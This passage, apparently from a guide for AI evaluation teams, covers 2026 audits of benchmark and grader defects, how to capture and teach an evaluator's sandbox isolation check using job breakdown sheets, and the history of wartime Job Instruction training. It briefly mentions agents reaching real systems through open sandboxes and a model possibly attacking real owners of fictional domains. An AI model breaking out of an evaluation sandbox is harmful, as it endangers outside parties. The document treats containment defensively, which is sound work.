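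In a small simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), double-checking caught one type of error much more often than another. The researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight. All the pairs told to double-check found the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked singly. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs found the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. With so few pairs the percentages are imprecise, but they differ too much between the two errors for a single miss rate, such as 0.1, to describe double-checking. A nurse can spot the wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to find the wrong dose. Similarly, a colleague checking an evaluator's configuration file may notice a wrong model name but accept a wrong spending limit, unless the procedure requires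 the colleague to work out the limit from the specification.

### What audits of AI evaluations measured in 2026

An evaluator can follow every step correctly and still report a wrong score if the test itself is faulty. A design defect in the tasks, the grader or the harness affects every run that uses that part, whereas an operator's error occurs in one particular setup. Several audits in 2026 found many design defects in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. These defect rates should not be used as estimates of how often evaluators make errors.

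In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare four parts of each task: the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the computing environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read one recorded at 100 hertz. Another task asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grading script looked for drug names.

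Both faults had passed several rounds of review involving nine subject experts. Tu and colleagues suggest that test creators become attached to their own solution and assume that unstated choices are obvious. Reviewers who have read the reference solution may fill the same gaps without noticing, so even experts would not provide an independent check. A better check would be to have someone attempt the task from the instructions alone.

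Experts also re-examined 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues, and a combination of five AI models found 20 of them. The audit cost less than $15. This is promising for a cheap first pass, but the models also flagged points that were not on the experts' list, and a person still has to decide which of those are real defects. The 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench can't be used to estimate the method's miss rate, because the method itself found them.

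Checking only suspect items can inflate a defect rate. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage does not apply to the whole set. The roughly 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

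Faults in the grading software can be harder to notice than faults in a task. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the published records of two leaderboards that rank AI agents. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), compared two programs for running a model as an airline's customer-service agent, one specific to that test and the other general-purpose. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose program often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures. The grader had scored 98% of the specialized program's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose program's. When Liu graded the rest under the same rule, the general-purpose program's accuracy on the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database rose from 30% to 43%, which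 eliminated a gap of 13 percentage points between the programs.

HAL also counted some model calls twice when it added up costs. In 70 of 134 runs the reported total was exactly double the true one, and one run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Both amounts look plausible, so an evaluator could not have spotted the error from the total alone. HAL's maintainers reproduced the faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard.

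*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a case closer to a mistake by the person running the test. The benchmark's grader works out the correct answer by applying the reference solution to the same database the agent has been using, and does not restore it afterwards. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it reads the score at once. Chen's harness scored each conversation again after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution, so agents that had failed appeared to have succeeded. When Chen replayed the 4,320 conversations against a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

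Chen describes this as a failure of integration and attributes part of it to the harness. The failure inflated the number of passes on the database check by 1,311. Dividing that by 4,320 does not give a human error probability, because all 1,311 extra passes came from one wrong assumption about how two pieces of software fitted together. Estimating how often people make such an assumption would require counting integrations, which none of these audits did. They also did not count how often evaluators forget a setting or launch the wrong configuration.

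A second person who verified Chen's setup step by step would probably have approved it. Chen's remedy was to run cases with known answers. A conversation in which the agent does nothing should fail, and the reference solution should pass. An evaluator can run both before the real test, and the instructions fit on any checklist. For HAL's fault, Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored. An evaluator who expects 100% and sees 51% knows to stop, even without understanding the grader's code.

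Chen also tested the audit by planting faults in the graders of three test systems. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults. The three misses were the same fault on each system, so rerunning the checks would not have found it. Automated checkers can miss the same faults as each other, just as people can, so a team that wants a second automated check should build it on a different principle.

### Remedies that come before training

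Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on a person's attention. The best option is to remove the step. If that is impossible, software can perform it, and if software can't, the system can block the run when someone gets the step wrong. Training and human checks come last, for errors the other measures don't prevent.

Evaluators cannot forget to close a network that is closed by default, as it already is at the start of a run on METR's platform. An organisation can go further by keeping all the usual settings in one approved template, so that evaluators enter only what differs between tests. If this cut the list from 40 steps to ten, about 1.0% of setups would contain an omission, because the handbook gives a lower omission probability, 0.001 per step, for check-off lists of ten items or fewer. That is slightly fewer than with 40 steps and an independent checker, and it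 takes none of a second person's time. The template must still be correct, because an error in it would affect every run.

Software suits steps with one right answer, such as copying the exact name of the model version or recording which code each run used. Unlike people, it does not get tired or defer to a senior colleague. But it can repeat a fault every time without anyone noticing. When Liu regraded old records with the other leaderboard's software, the software misidentified the format of four files. It printed warnings but kept running, and produced scores 59 to 82 points too low.

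For isolation, the harness could run the connection test automatically and start the agent only if the attempt to connect fails. The people who build this check should test it by opening the network on purpose, with no agent running, and confirming that the check blocks the launch. They should also decide what happens when the connection test crashes, because a badly written check could record a missing result as a pass, much as HAL recorded a missing grade as a failure. This check would probably have stopped the runs in Irregular's open environments, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which went through an intermediary server.

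SPAR-H suggests that training can do little to offset bad equipment. It halves the probability of an error for a high level of experience and training, but multiplies it by 50 for missing or misleading displays and controls. An expert with a misleading display would therefore still be 25 times as likely to err as an average operator with an adequate one. These factors come from nuclear plants and are no more precise than the other figures, but Hawk's misleadingly named "bridge" setting is the kind of control they describe. Renaming the setting or removing it from the menu would help more people than a lesson on what it means, including people who join after the lesson.

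People still need training for the steps that software cannot handle or that nobody has automated yet. For the isolated sandbox, these include choosing which addresses the test needs, comparing the final settings with the specification, and knowing whom to call when a connection that should fail succeeds.

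## Breaking a job down so that it can be taught

To teach someone to isolate a sandbox, a trainer needs an accurate account of how a good evaluator does it. Studies of surgeons suggest that the team's best evaluator would leave out about half of the job or more when explaining it, even if that person teaches well and tries to be thorough. Trainers can recover much of the rest by watching the expert work and asking questions. They can then write up the full account on a job breakdown sheet, a one-page table that dates from American factory training in the Second World War.

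### What experts leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The learners were junior doctors who were only watching. The researchers had told the surgeons to think aloud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards each surgeon went over the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything missing. One of the researchers then reviewed the video and questioned each surgeon about the thinking behind the work. From these interviews the team drew up a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and compared it with what the surgeons had said on film. (The paper also gives the number of decisions as 14, but its appendix lists 16.)

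| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained well enough to show how | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Surgeon C mentioned half the steps but explained how to do only about a quarter of them. A learner may be told to pass the camera round a bend in the bowel but not how hard it is safe to push, which is one of the decisions on the list. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers.

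The study was small, and the list came from the same three surgeons, so it may have gaps. The researchers also scored only what the surgeons said. A surgeon got no credit for showing a step without describing it, which makes the teaching look worse than it was. Watching would have helped less with the decisions, because a surgeon who decides to carry on as before looks the same as one who never considered changing course.

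A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), had a better standard of comparison. It covers three experts who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three more surgeons helped establish the reference list of 46 items used for comparison. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

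The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts run several steps together without the thought a beginner has to give each one. Experts can still recall much of what they leave out when someone asks the right question. In the 2014 study, the surgeons described 44% of the items when they recalled the procedure freely and 66% when an interviewer prompted them. Sullivan's team therefore overstated the loss when it wrote that experts have "literally lost access" to the details.

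Both teams used cognitive task analysis, a set of techniques for finding out what an expert notices, knows and decides during a job, as well as what an observer can see. There is fairly good evidence that teaching improves when its content comes from such an analysis. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined the studies that had compared it with other ways of deciding what to teach, and found an average effect (Hedges's g) of 0.871. Hedges's g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught from a cognitive task analysis would outscore about 81% of the other group.

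There were fairly few studies, and the effect varied a lot with the type of analysis and the setting, so nobody should expect exactly this gain from a course for evaluators. Evidence from surgery also supports this kind of training. In 2008, Sullivan and colleagues knew of two randomized trials, both with favourable results. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* cites later work on hip replacement in which such training led to faster procedures, fewer errors and more accurate placement of the artificial socket.

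### Getting the procedure out of an expert

The trainer should begin by watching the expert do the job for real. For work on a computer, a screen recording with the expert talking over it is enough, and a saved list of commands will show anything the expert did without mentioning it.

The trainer then plays the recording back with the evaluator, pausing after each action to ask what has changed. Suppose the evaluator opened a folder, opened a file, scrolled through it and closed it. The actions changed nothing in the sandbox, but the evaluator now knows which network settings the run will use. The four actions therefore make up one step, which is to read the final settings.

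Next, the trainer asks what would make each step fail. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide for people who design assessments of surgeons, has good questions for this. Interviewers go through a procedure with experts step by step, asking what information is missing, what good and bad performance look like, which errors the experts have made or seen, and what skills the step requires. They also ask which step matters most to the patient's outcome.

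Asking experts about particular events also helps. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists reviews of critical incidents among the common techniques, along with observation, thinking aloud and questions that cue the expert's memory. A trainer could ask an evaluator to describe the last time a sandbox looked isolated but wasn't.

Small unexplained actions are also worth asking about. For example, the evaluator might try to connect to an outside address, see the attempt fail as it should, and open a second window before moving on. When the trainer asks why, she explains that she is checking whether the address is up, because if it were down, the attempt would have failed even on an open network. She probably would not have mentioned this if the trainer had not noticed the second window.

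A second expert then does the same job without seeing the draft. If one expert describes 66% of the items under questioning, two experts whose omissions were unrelated would cover about 88% between them, and three about 96%. Real experts probably do worse because the same steps tend to become automatic for everyone. Sullivan's team cites research in other fields that puts the number of experts needed at two to five. Where the experts differ, the trainer should ask both for their reasons. One of them may have forgotten something or have a habit that makes no difference, or the team may never have agreed on the right way to do it.

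Finally, a novice follows the draft while the expert watches silently. Each question or mistake reveals a gap in the draft. For the isolation check, the novice should use the draft to check two practice environments with no agent in them, one closed and one that the trainer has deliberately left open. If the novice follows every line and still passes the open one, the draft is wrong.

Sullivan's team spent about 30 hours breaking down colonoscopy, and cites an estimate by Clark and Estes that each hour of expertise captured takes 30 to 35 hours of work. At that rate, a half-hour isolation check would need 15 to 18 hours. Following the surgical guidance typically takes more than 15 experts and three to six months. That may be reasonable for an assessment that many hospitals will use, but a harness that changes weekly would have changed at least a dozen times before the interviews ended.

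### The three columns of the sheet

The original form had two columns, one for important steps and one for key points. Trainers now add a third column for reasons. AllAboutLean's *JI* credits this addition to the University of Chicago's business school in about 1967.

An important step is a part of the job that moves the work forward. An action counts as a step if the answer to the playback question, "Is anything different afterwards?", is yes. Otherwise, it belongs inside a larger step. AllAboutLean warns against listing every little movement. Its example, tying a knot that keeps electrical wires from pulling out of their housing, has only five steps.

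A key point is a detail that determines whether the step succeeds, prevents an injury or makes the step easier. Anything that does none of these stays off the sheet. In the knot example, the first step is to untwist and straighten the ends of the wire, and its key point is to untwist about six inches. *TWI Job Instruction As a Way of Sharing High Value Knowledge* (Graupp, 2014) gives the example of bolting a lid onto a machine. The engineer's instruction is to tighten the bolts. An experienced operator knows that if they are too tight, the lid will be hard to remove next time, so the key point is how tight to make them.

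The reasons column explains why each key point matters. *Job Instruction*, written by someone who took a course in the method in 2025, calls this column critical because people who know the reason for an action remember it better and can adapt when the situation changes.

Graupp, who trains instructors in the method, describes how he and a student found a key point at a medical products manufacturer. The student was a young engineer responsible for a job that only three people in the plant could do, all of them close to retirement. The job was to wrap sterile paper around a tray of surgical instruments so that a nurse could open the whole wrap by pulling one tucked corner. The engineer didn't know how to do it, so she and Graupp went to the production floor and asked one of the three to teach them.

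The operator explained that at one point she creased the paper with the lower part of her palms while holding the outer ends snug, which made the wrap fit tightly. The step is to crease the paper, the key point is to use the lower palms with the ends held snug, and the reason is the tight fit. An engineer writing instructions at a desk would probably have included only "crease the paper". The next day, the operator taught the job to a classmate in about 20 minutes. Graupp does not report how well the classmate's wraps held up in use, so the story is better evidence of how to find a key point than of how quickly people can learn a skilled job.

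The wording should be short because the learner hears it while watching a demonstration. Graupp would write "snugly, with a twist" where a technical procedure might use a full sentence about twisting wires to hold them against a plate. Getting this right takes several attempts. In *Job Instruction*, a sheet for a job that takes less than a minute was on its fourth revision.

The sheet is the trainer's notes and does not replace the full procedure. It leaves out what the trainer can assume the learner knows, such as how to log in. Evaluators still need a checklist when they do the job alone.

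### An example sheet for the isolation check

The sheet below is an example that no team has tested. It covers the job of confirming that a test environment is isolated before launching an agent. It applies to tests that allow no internet access.

| Important step | Key points | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the specification | Written and agreed with the customer; rules out internet access | Each side may have assumed something different |
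| 2. Read the final settings | What the platform will use, not the file you wrote | Defaults and task code can override your file |
| | Every component | One component can put others online |
| | Provider's web search and code execution off | They run outside the sandbox |
| 3. Check the fictional names | Every company and domain, on the day of the run | The model may attack a real owner; someone may have registered the name recently |
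| | Look up the registration, not just the website | A registered domain may have no website |
| 4. Read the limits in the prompt | Worded as orders: "Do not access the internet" | An order still applies if the network is open |
| 5. Start the environment, no agent | Same template and settings as the real run | A test of another setup proves nothing about this one |
| 6. Try to connect out from inside | Use an outside address that your team controls; check that it is up | If it is down, the attempt fails even on an open network |
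| | Every machine the agent can use; by name and by number | A block on names may not block numbers |
| | Pass: the attempts ran and nothing reached the address | A crashed test also delivers nothing |
| 7. Record "go" or "stop" | Stop for any wrong setting, real name or outside contact | Each could lead the agent to a real system |
| | No retry and no repair; call the person named in the specification | A second try can hide the fault |
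| | Write down what you saw and when | Others may need it to recognise the same fault |
| 8. Launch what you tested | After any change, go back to step 2 | A change can reopen the network |

The stop rule leaves the evaluator nothing to negotiate when a deadline is close. It also requires an entry even when everything is in order, so a missing entry means nobody finished the check. Before anyone uses the sheet, the team should fill in the name and phone number of the person to call, and add a deputy for nights and holidays.

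A test that needs some internet access requires a different sheet, and no sheet can determine which addresses to approve. Similarly, *Job Instruction* says that the way instructors teach from these sheets works best for jobs with few decision branches.

### Skill that passed only through personal contact

Some details go unrecorded even when people try to write everything down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British scientists learned to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff in depth. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser,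 or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

One of the missing details was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode so long that its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

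Scientists could also be careful about the wrong thing. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossible. An American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly well.

Secrecy explains part of Collins's result. Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to establish that they had been first, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. Also, once someone knows that the wire must be short, they can easily write that on a breakdown sheet. The laser study is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge which details to write down than that the details are impossible to write down.

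Some of the knowledge in Collins's later study was harder to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of a sapphire crystal's quality factor, which is higher the more slowly the crystal stops ringing after it is set vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but Western groups could not get above about 50 million. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team measured more than 100 million in June 1999, after he had spent a second week in their laboratory.

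The thread that held the crystal needed a thin film of grease, and the physicists could not put the right amount into words. Their Russian visitor sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team also learned patience from him. They had tended to accept a result after getting the same value several times in a morning, whereas he would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

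The Glasgow team learned the Moscow method through contact, after many failures of its own. Contact was not strictly necessary even here, since an Australian group said in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently.

Collins lists several reasons why a visit can teach what a document doesn't. Experts may keep a trick to themselves, or a journal may have no room for it. The expert may not realise the learner needs to hear something, and the learner does not know what to ask. Some things have to be seen or felt. Experts may not know that one of their habits matters, and people have abilities they cannot explain, such as forming acceptable phrases in their own language.

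Careful questioning can uncover a trick that the expert kept quiet or never thought to mention, and the trainer can then add it to the sheet. A sample works better than a description for things that have to be seen or felt. Graupp describes a foundry where workers disagreed about what counted as a smooth wax surface. The trainer made a plastic cylinder whose surface went gradually from too rough to just right, and learners ran their fingers along it. For the isolation check, a trainer could save the output of a blocked connection, an open one and a crashed test to show learners what each looks like. The essay site Nintil proposes, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that large libraries of examples with their context could speed up the learning of tacit skills.

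A habit that nobody recognises as important is harder to find. Nintil describes Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. Recreating it took years and millions of dollars, although the engineers had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on it the first time. The process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the original team knew about, so interviews could not have uncovered it. Comparing the work of two experts who get different results is more likely to reveal such a habit.

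Evaluators have an advantage over laser builders because they can copy a working software environment almost exactly, which preserves many details even if no one has noticed them. But newcomers don't learn to sense that something is wrong by copying an environment, so they should also spend time working beside an expert.

Collins suggested that scientists report how hard a measurement was, including how many attempts it took at first and how many it takes now. A trainer could add a similar note to a breakdown sheet. A newcomer who knows that the isolation check normally takes half an hour has reason to be suspicious after finishing it in five minutes.

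### Keeping the sheet current

When a harness changes every week, a good sheet can soon become wrong, and some parts go out of date much faster than others. Evaluators will need to test the network from inside the sandbox for as long as agents run in one, but the command for doing so may change within days. Commands, file names and menu labels should therefore go in a script or a linked page stored with the harness's code, so that an engineer who renames a setting can correct the instruction in the same change.

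Each sheet also needs an owner. An engineer writing for the Lean Enterprise Institute describes a company where technicians had trained one another in a chain, and the process had changed as it was passed along. The company then made an experienced technician the "process expert" for each process, who alone could train others in it and was responsible for updating the sheet. The engineer also recommends the sheets to young companies whose processes change daily, because they are the simplest documentation that captures the details most likely to affect the result. This is one practitioner's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but the arrangement would suit an evaluation team.

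The owner should write on the sheet which version of the harness they last tested it with. If a new version affects launching, networking or settings, the owner works through the sheet in one closed practice environment and one open one before anyone uses that version for a real test. If each run takes half an hour, doing both every week would take about 52 hours a year. That is a lot of work for one sheet, so a team should reserve these checks for jobs in which an error could harm outsiders, and automate as much of the checking as possible.

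The reasons column helps the owner decide what to remove. If the harness starts to look up every domain in the prompt and block the launch when one is registered, evaluators no longer need to check domains by hand in step 3, but they still have to check company names. Without the reasons, owners tend to keep old lines in case they matter, and the sheet grows until people stop reading it.

Trained evaluators who work from memory will keep doing the old step after the sheet changes, so the owner should show them the new one and mark the changed line with a date for anyone who was away. If changes arrive faster than the owner can test them, the team can keep high-risk tests on the last version that passed and move other work to the new one.

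## Teaching the job: the Job Instruction method and its record

The breakdown sheet is part of a method called Job Instruction, which the US government taught to factory supervisors during the Second World War. Using the sheet, an instructor prepares the learner, demonstrates the job, has the learner do it and explain it, and then follows up. Firms that took the government's courses later outperformed similar firms that did not, but it is less clear how much of that advantage came from the teaching. In the most famous success, training for lens grinders fell from five years to a few months, but much of the reduction came from making the job smaller.

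### From shipyards to war factories

In 1917 the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a US government shipbuilding agency, wanted ten times as many shipyard workers. It hired Charles R. Allen, a vocational instructor from Massachusetts, who described his way of training them in *The Instructor, The Man and The Job* (1919). *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) summarises Allen's four steps as show, tell, do and check.

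The government returned to Allen's method in August 1940, when it set up the Training Within Industry programme (TWI). American factories had more war orders than they could fill, and they expected to lose workers to the draft. The War Manpower Commission's *More Production Through Training* (1943) describes TWI as an advisory service that could enter a plant only with management's cooperation. Many of TWI's staff were training specialists on loan from private companies.

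TWI ran three courses for supervisors. Job Instruction taught them to break in new workers, Job Methods to simplify the work, and Job Relations to gain people's cooperation. Each course took ten hours, in five meetings of at most ten people. The first meeting was a demonstration, and in the other four, supervisors showed how they would apply the method to jobs in their own plant. Instructors had to follow a manual closely. By the time TWI closed in September 1945, 1,750,650 people had taken at least one course.

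TWI reached that many people with a staff that peaked at 415 because it trained volunteer instructors, who taught supervisors, who taught the workers. An AI company could do something similar on a small scale. The surgeons who left out half of a procedure while teaching it were excellent at performing it, so a company should not assume that its best evaluator can teach without practice.

### The four steps

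TWI gave supervisors a pocket card with instructions to prepare before the learner arrived by setting a timetable for who should learn what, breaking the job down, getting the equipment ready and arranging the workplace the way the worker would have to keep it. For the isolation check, the instructor should confirm beforehand that the practice environment starts and that the learner's account has the permissions it will have in real work. Otherwise, fixing a login may take up the lesson.

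The first step is to prepare the learner. The instructor puts the learner at ease, names the job, explains why it matters and asks what the learner already knows. The Office of Production Management's *How to Train Production Operators* (1940), a TWI leaflet for experienced workers about to train a newcomer, begins by reminding them how they felt on their own first day. Asking about earlier experience saves time and can uncover a wrong belief the learner has brought from another job. The learner should sit beside the instructor and see the same screen.

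In the second step, the instructor presents the job. Instructors today usually demonstrate it three times. They name only the important steps the first time, add the key points the second time, and add the reasons the third time. A beginner who hears everything at once has to work out which details matter while following the screen. If the job is long, the instructor teaches only part of it that day.

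The third step is the tryout. The learner does the job without commentary, and the instructor corrects any error immediately so that the learner doesn't practise it. The learner then repeats the job three times, naming the steps the first time, adding the key points the second time and the reasons the third. The instructor continues until there is no doubt that the learner understands.

The learner talks because correct actions can hide a misunderstanding. Someone who has just watched three demonstrations can copy them without knowing what any of them was for, and the instructor can't see the difference on the screen. The instructor listens for a missing key point, vague phrases such as "make sure it's all fine", and a wrong reason for a right action. A learner who repeats the instructor's exact words may only be reciting, and a good way to check is to ask, "What would you see if the test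 had crashed?"

Explaining the job also makes the learner recall it instead of following along, which probably helps them remember it. But a good explanation ten minutes after a demonstration is weak evidence that they will still remember the job a month later.

In the fourth step, follow-up, the instructor lets the learner work alone, names someone to ask for help, and checks the work often at first, then gradually stops checking. The card ended with the slogan "If the worker hasn't learned, the instructor hasn't taught." The slogan is unfair to some instructors, but it makes instructors look for faults in the lesson before they blame the learner.

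### A short lesson on the isolation test

Suppose Maria, an experienced evaluator, is teaching Tom, who joined last week from a company with a different platform. The full isolation check takes about half an hour, so three demonstrations and four attempts would take three and a half hours. Maria therefore teaches only steps 5 to 7 of the example sheet: start the environment with no agent in it, try to connect out, and record "go" or "stop". These steps take about five minutes, so all seven run-throughs take about 35.

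She has prepared two practice environments that look identical. One blocks all outside connections, while the other blocks those made by domain name but allows those made by IP address. She also controls a server outside both environments, and its log shows whether any connection has arrived.

Maria asks Tom how he checked isolation in his last job. He says he never checked it, because the platform blocked the internet by default. She tells him how an open environment led to the breaches of 2026. Tom now has a reason to care about the next half hour, and Maria knows that he tends to trust defaults.

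She demonstrates on the closed environment. On the first run she says little more than "start it with no agent", "try to connect out" and "record go or stop". On the second she adds the key points, including that the server must be up and that Tom should try to connect to it both by name and by number. On the third she gives the reasons. She also shows him the saved output of a crashed test.

On his first attempt, Tom forgets to check that the server is up. Maria stops him and has him check before he continues. His second and third attempts go well, and he names every key point. On the fourth, she asks why he tries the number as well as the name, and he says it is in case he has mistyped the name.

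Tom did everything on the screen correctly, so Maria could not have discovered his belief by watching. Holding it, he would reasonably skip the number whenever he had pasted the name from a file. Maria gives him the other environment without telling him how it differs. The connection by name fails, the connection by number succeeds, and the server's log shows that it arrived. Tom can now explain the key point from what he saw.

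He writes "stop" and opens the settings file to fix the fault. Maria asks what the sheet has under "stop", and he finds "no retry and no repair". They go over why, and he rings the person named in the practice specification. For follow-up, Maria sits with him during his next two real setups and reviews the third afterwards. She also gives him the name of a colleague to ask when she is away.

Maria could have explained all of this in five minutes, but Tom would probably have agreed with her and kept his wrong idea about the number.

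### The lens grinders

TWI's first assignment, in 1940, was to address a shortage of lens grinders. According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, arms production urgently needed 350 more, and the trade took five years or more to master. TWI's team studied the work and found that it consisted of twenty operations, only a few of which required precision. Employers had assumed that a grinder had to master all twenty to be qualified.

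Accounts of the result differ. AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, which draws on TWI's final report, gives a reduction from sixty months to less than four. Other writers give four to six months by the end of 1940 and less than six weeks by 1945. These figures may describe different dates, plants or parts of the job. The Office of Production Management published the government's own account, *Training within industry. Precision lens grinding* (1941), as the first in a series of examples of the programme's work, so it had a strong incentive to choose a striking case.

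The comparison is also between two different jobs. The old grinder learned twenty operations, while the new one may have learned only a few. If the twenty operations had taken equally long to learn, each would have taken three of the sixty months, and a worker assigned to just one would have been ready in three months without any improvement in the teaching. This calculation is rough, because the precision operations must have taken longer than average and the simple ones less. Still, splitting the work could account for most or even all of the reduction.

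TWI did not claim to produce full craftsmen this quickly. The War Manpower Commission distinguished production specialists, who received intensive instruction in basic operations, from all-round mechanics, who needed an apprenticeship. An apprentice might gain a craftsman's experience in three to four years, while a specialist who moved up one job at a time could take two or three times as long or more, and many would never gain it. Splitting the job filled vacancies quickly but left the plant with fewer people who understood the whole process.

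An evaluation team faces the same choice. A newcomer could learn the connection test in a morning and run it for everyone, while experienced staff continue to choose the permitted addresses. The newcomer would be doing useful work within days, but this division would create another handover, with the same risk of misunderstanding as the one between Anthropic and Irregular. The person running the test should therefore at least read the specification, even if someone else wrote it. In the lens grinders' case, finding out which operations needed precision probably helped more than any improvement in how supervisors explained them, which is a good reason to do the breakdown first.

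### What the plants reported

TWI also collected results from about 600 plants that had used its courses and reported voluntarily. In the final tally, in September 1945, 86% of them claimed to have raised production by at least 25%, and 55% claimed to have cut scrap by at least 25%. All of them claimed to have cut training time by at least 25%. Bianchi and Giorcelli cite an electrical manufacturer whose defective products fell by 50% within a month of the Job Instruction course.

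A success rate of 100% is suspicious, because even an excellent course would fail in some plants where a manager lost interest or the supervisors never used the training. Plants where the course failed had little reason to write to Washington. Bianchi and Giorcelli count 6,056 firms that received training, and the firms that applied had six plants each on average, so 600 reports would cover only a small share of the plants.

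Selective reporting can produce such figures even if the training does nothing. Suppose that production rose by at least 25% in a third of all plants for unrelated reasons, and that those plants were 12 times as likely to report as the others. Then 86% of the reports would show a rise of that size, the same share that TWI published. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the reports are consistent with both a very good course and a useless one.

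Production could have risen for many reasons other than the training. Factories were switching to war products, and output usually climbs quickly in the first months of making something new, even without a course. TWI had also trained the people who reported on it, and some of them were probably grateful. An AI company that asks its evaluators whether a course helped will face similar problems, particularly if only the enthusiastic ones reply.

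### A comparison of trained and untrained firms

Bianchi and Giorcelli had much better evidence, because they could compare trained firms with others that wanted the training but did not get it. They identified all 11,575 firms that applied to TWI and matched them to financial reports from 1935 to 1955. TWI had hoped to give every applicant all three courses, but it ran out of money and people. 48% of the applicants received no training, and only 7% received all three courses.

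Which firms missed out depended largely on the supply of instructors. TWI divided the country into 364 subdistricts and accepted applications in ten separate rounds. To save time, it trained each instructor to teach only one of the three courses. Most instructors were volunteers whose employers had temporarily released them. They returned to their home subdistrict, visited firms in the order in which the firms had applied, and went back to their usual job after one round. A firm could therefore miss Job Instruction because the volunteers nearby in that round taught a different course. Where most instructors taught Job Instruction, a firm's chance of receiving it as its first course was 21.5 percentage points higher, more than double the average chance.

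The study was not a randomized trial, so the economists checked whether TWI had favoured promising firms. Fifteen characteristics, including sales, size and number of strikes, did not predict which firms received training. Trained and untrained firms had also followed the same trends in the five years before the programme. The main analysis compared firms in the same county and industry and accounted for when each had applied, since managers who applied early might have run better companies anyway.

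Within a year of the training, sales at firms that took just one of the three courses rose by 5.3% relative to firms that took none. The difference peaked at 21.7% in the eighth year and was 16% in the tenth. The trained firms also had higher total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. The difference was 6% at first and 27% after ten years.

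Ten years on, 90% of the trained firms were still in business, compared with 64% of the untrained firms. This complicates the comparison of sales, because the main analysis includes only firms that lasted the whole period. If the weakest untrained firms had closed, the remaining ones would have been unusually strong, making the training look less effective than it was. The estimates were larger when the economists included firms that had opened or closed during that period. The results changed little when they removed the top or bottom quarter of trained firms by initial performance.

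Bianchi and Giorcelli point out that this effect, though it may seem implausibly large for a ten-hour course, is similar to or smaller than what other studies of management training and consulting have found. The supervisors also did more than attend the course, since TWI expected them to pass the methods on to everyone in the firm, and many firms had hundreds of supervisors. The firms that applied were large but had been poorly managed before the training.

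The Journal of Political Economy published Bianchi and Giorcelli's study in 2022. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced its main findings in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, a comment that takes its title from the original. They also changed the sample and tried other statistical methods for comparing firms before and after training. All the estimates remained statistically significant and about as large. They had some difficulty reproducing the results and recommended that journals tighten their rules on sharing code.

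This makes an error in the statistical analysis less likely. But Lima and colleagues used data the original economists provided, so they could not have caught mistakes in copying the wartime records or in matching firms to their accounts. An independent team would have to return to the archives to check for those mistakes.

### What Job Instruction changed by itself

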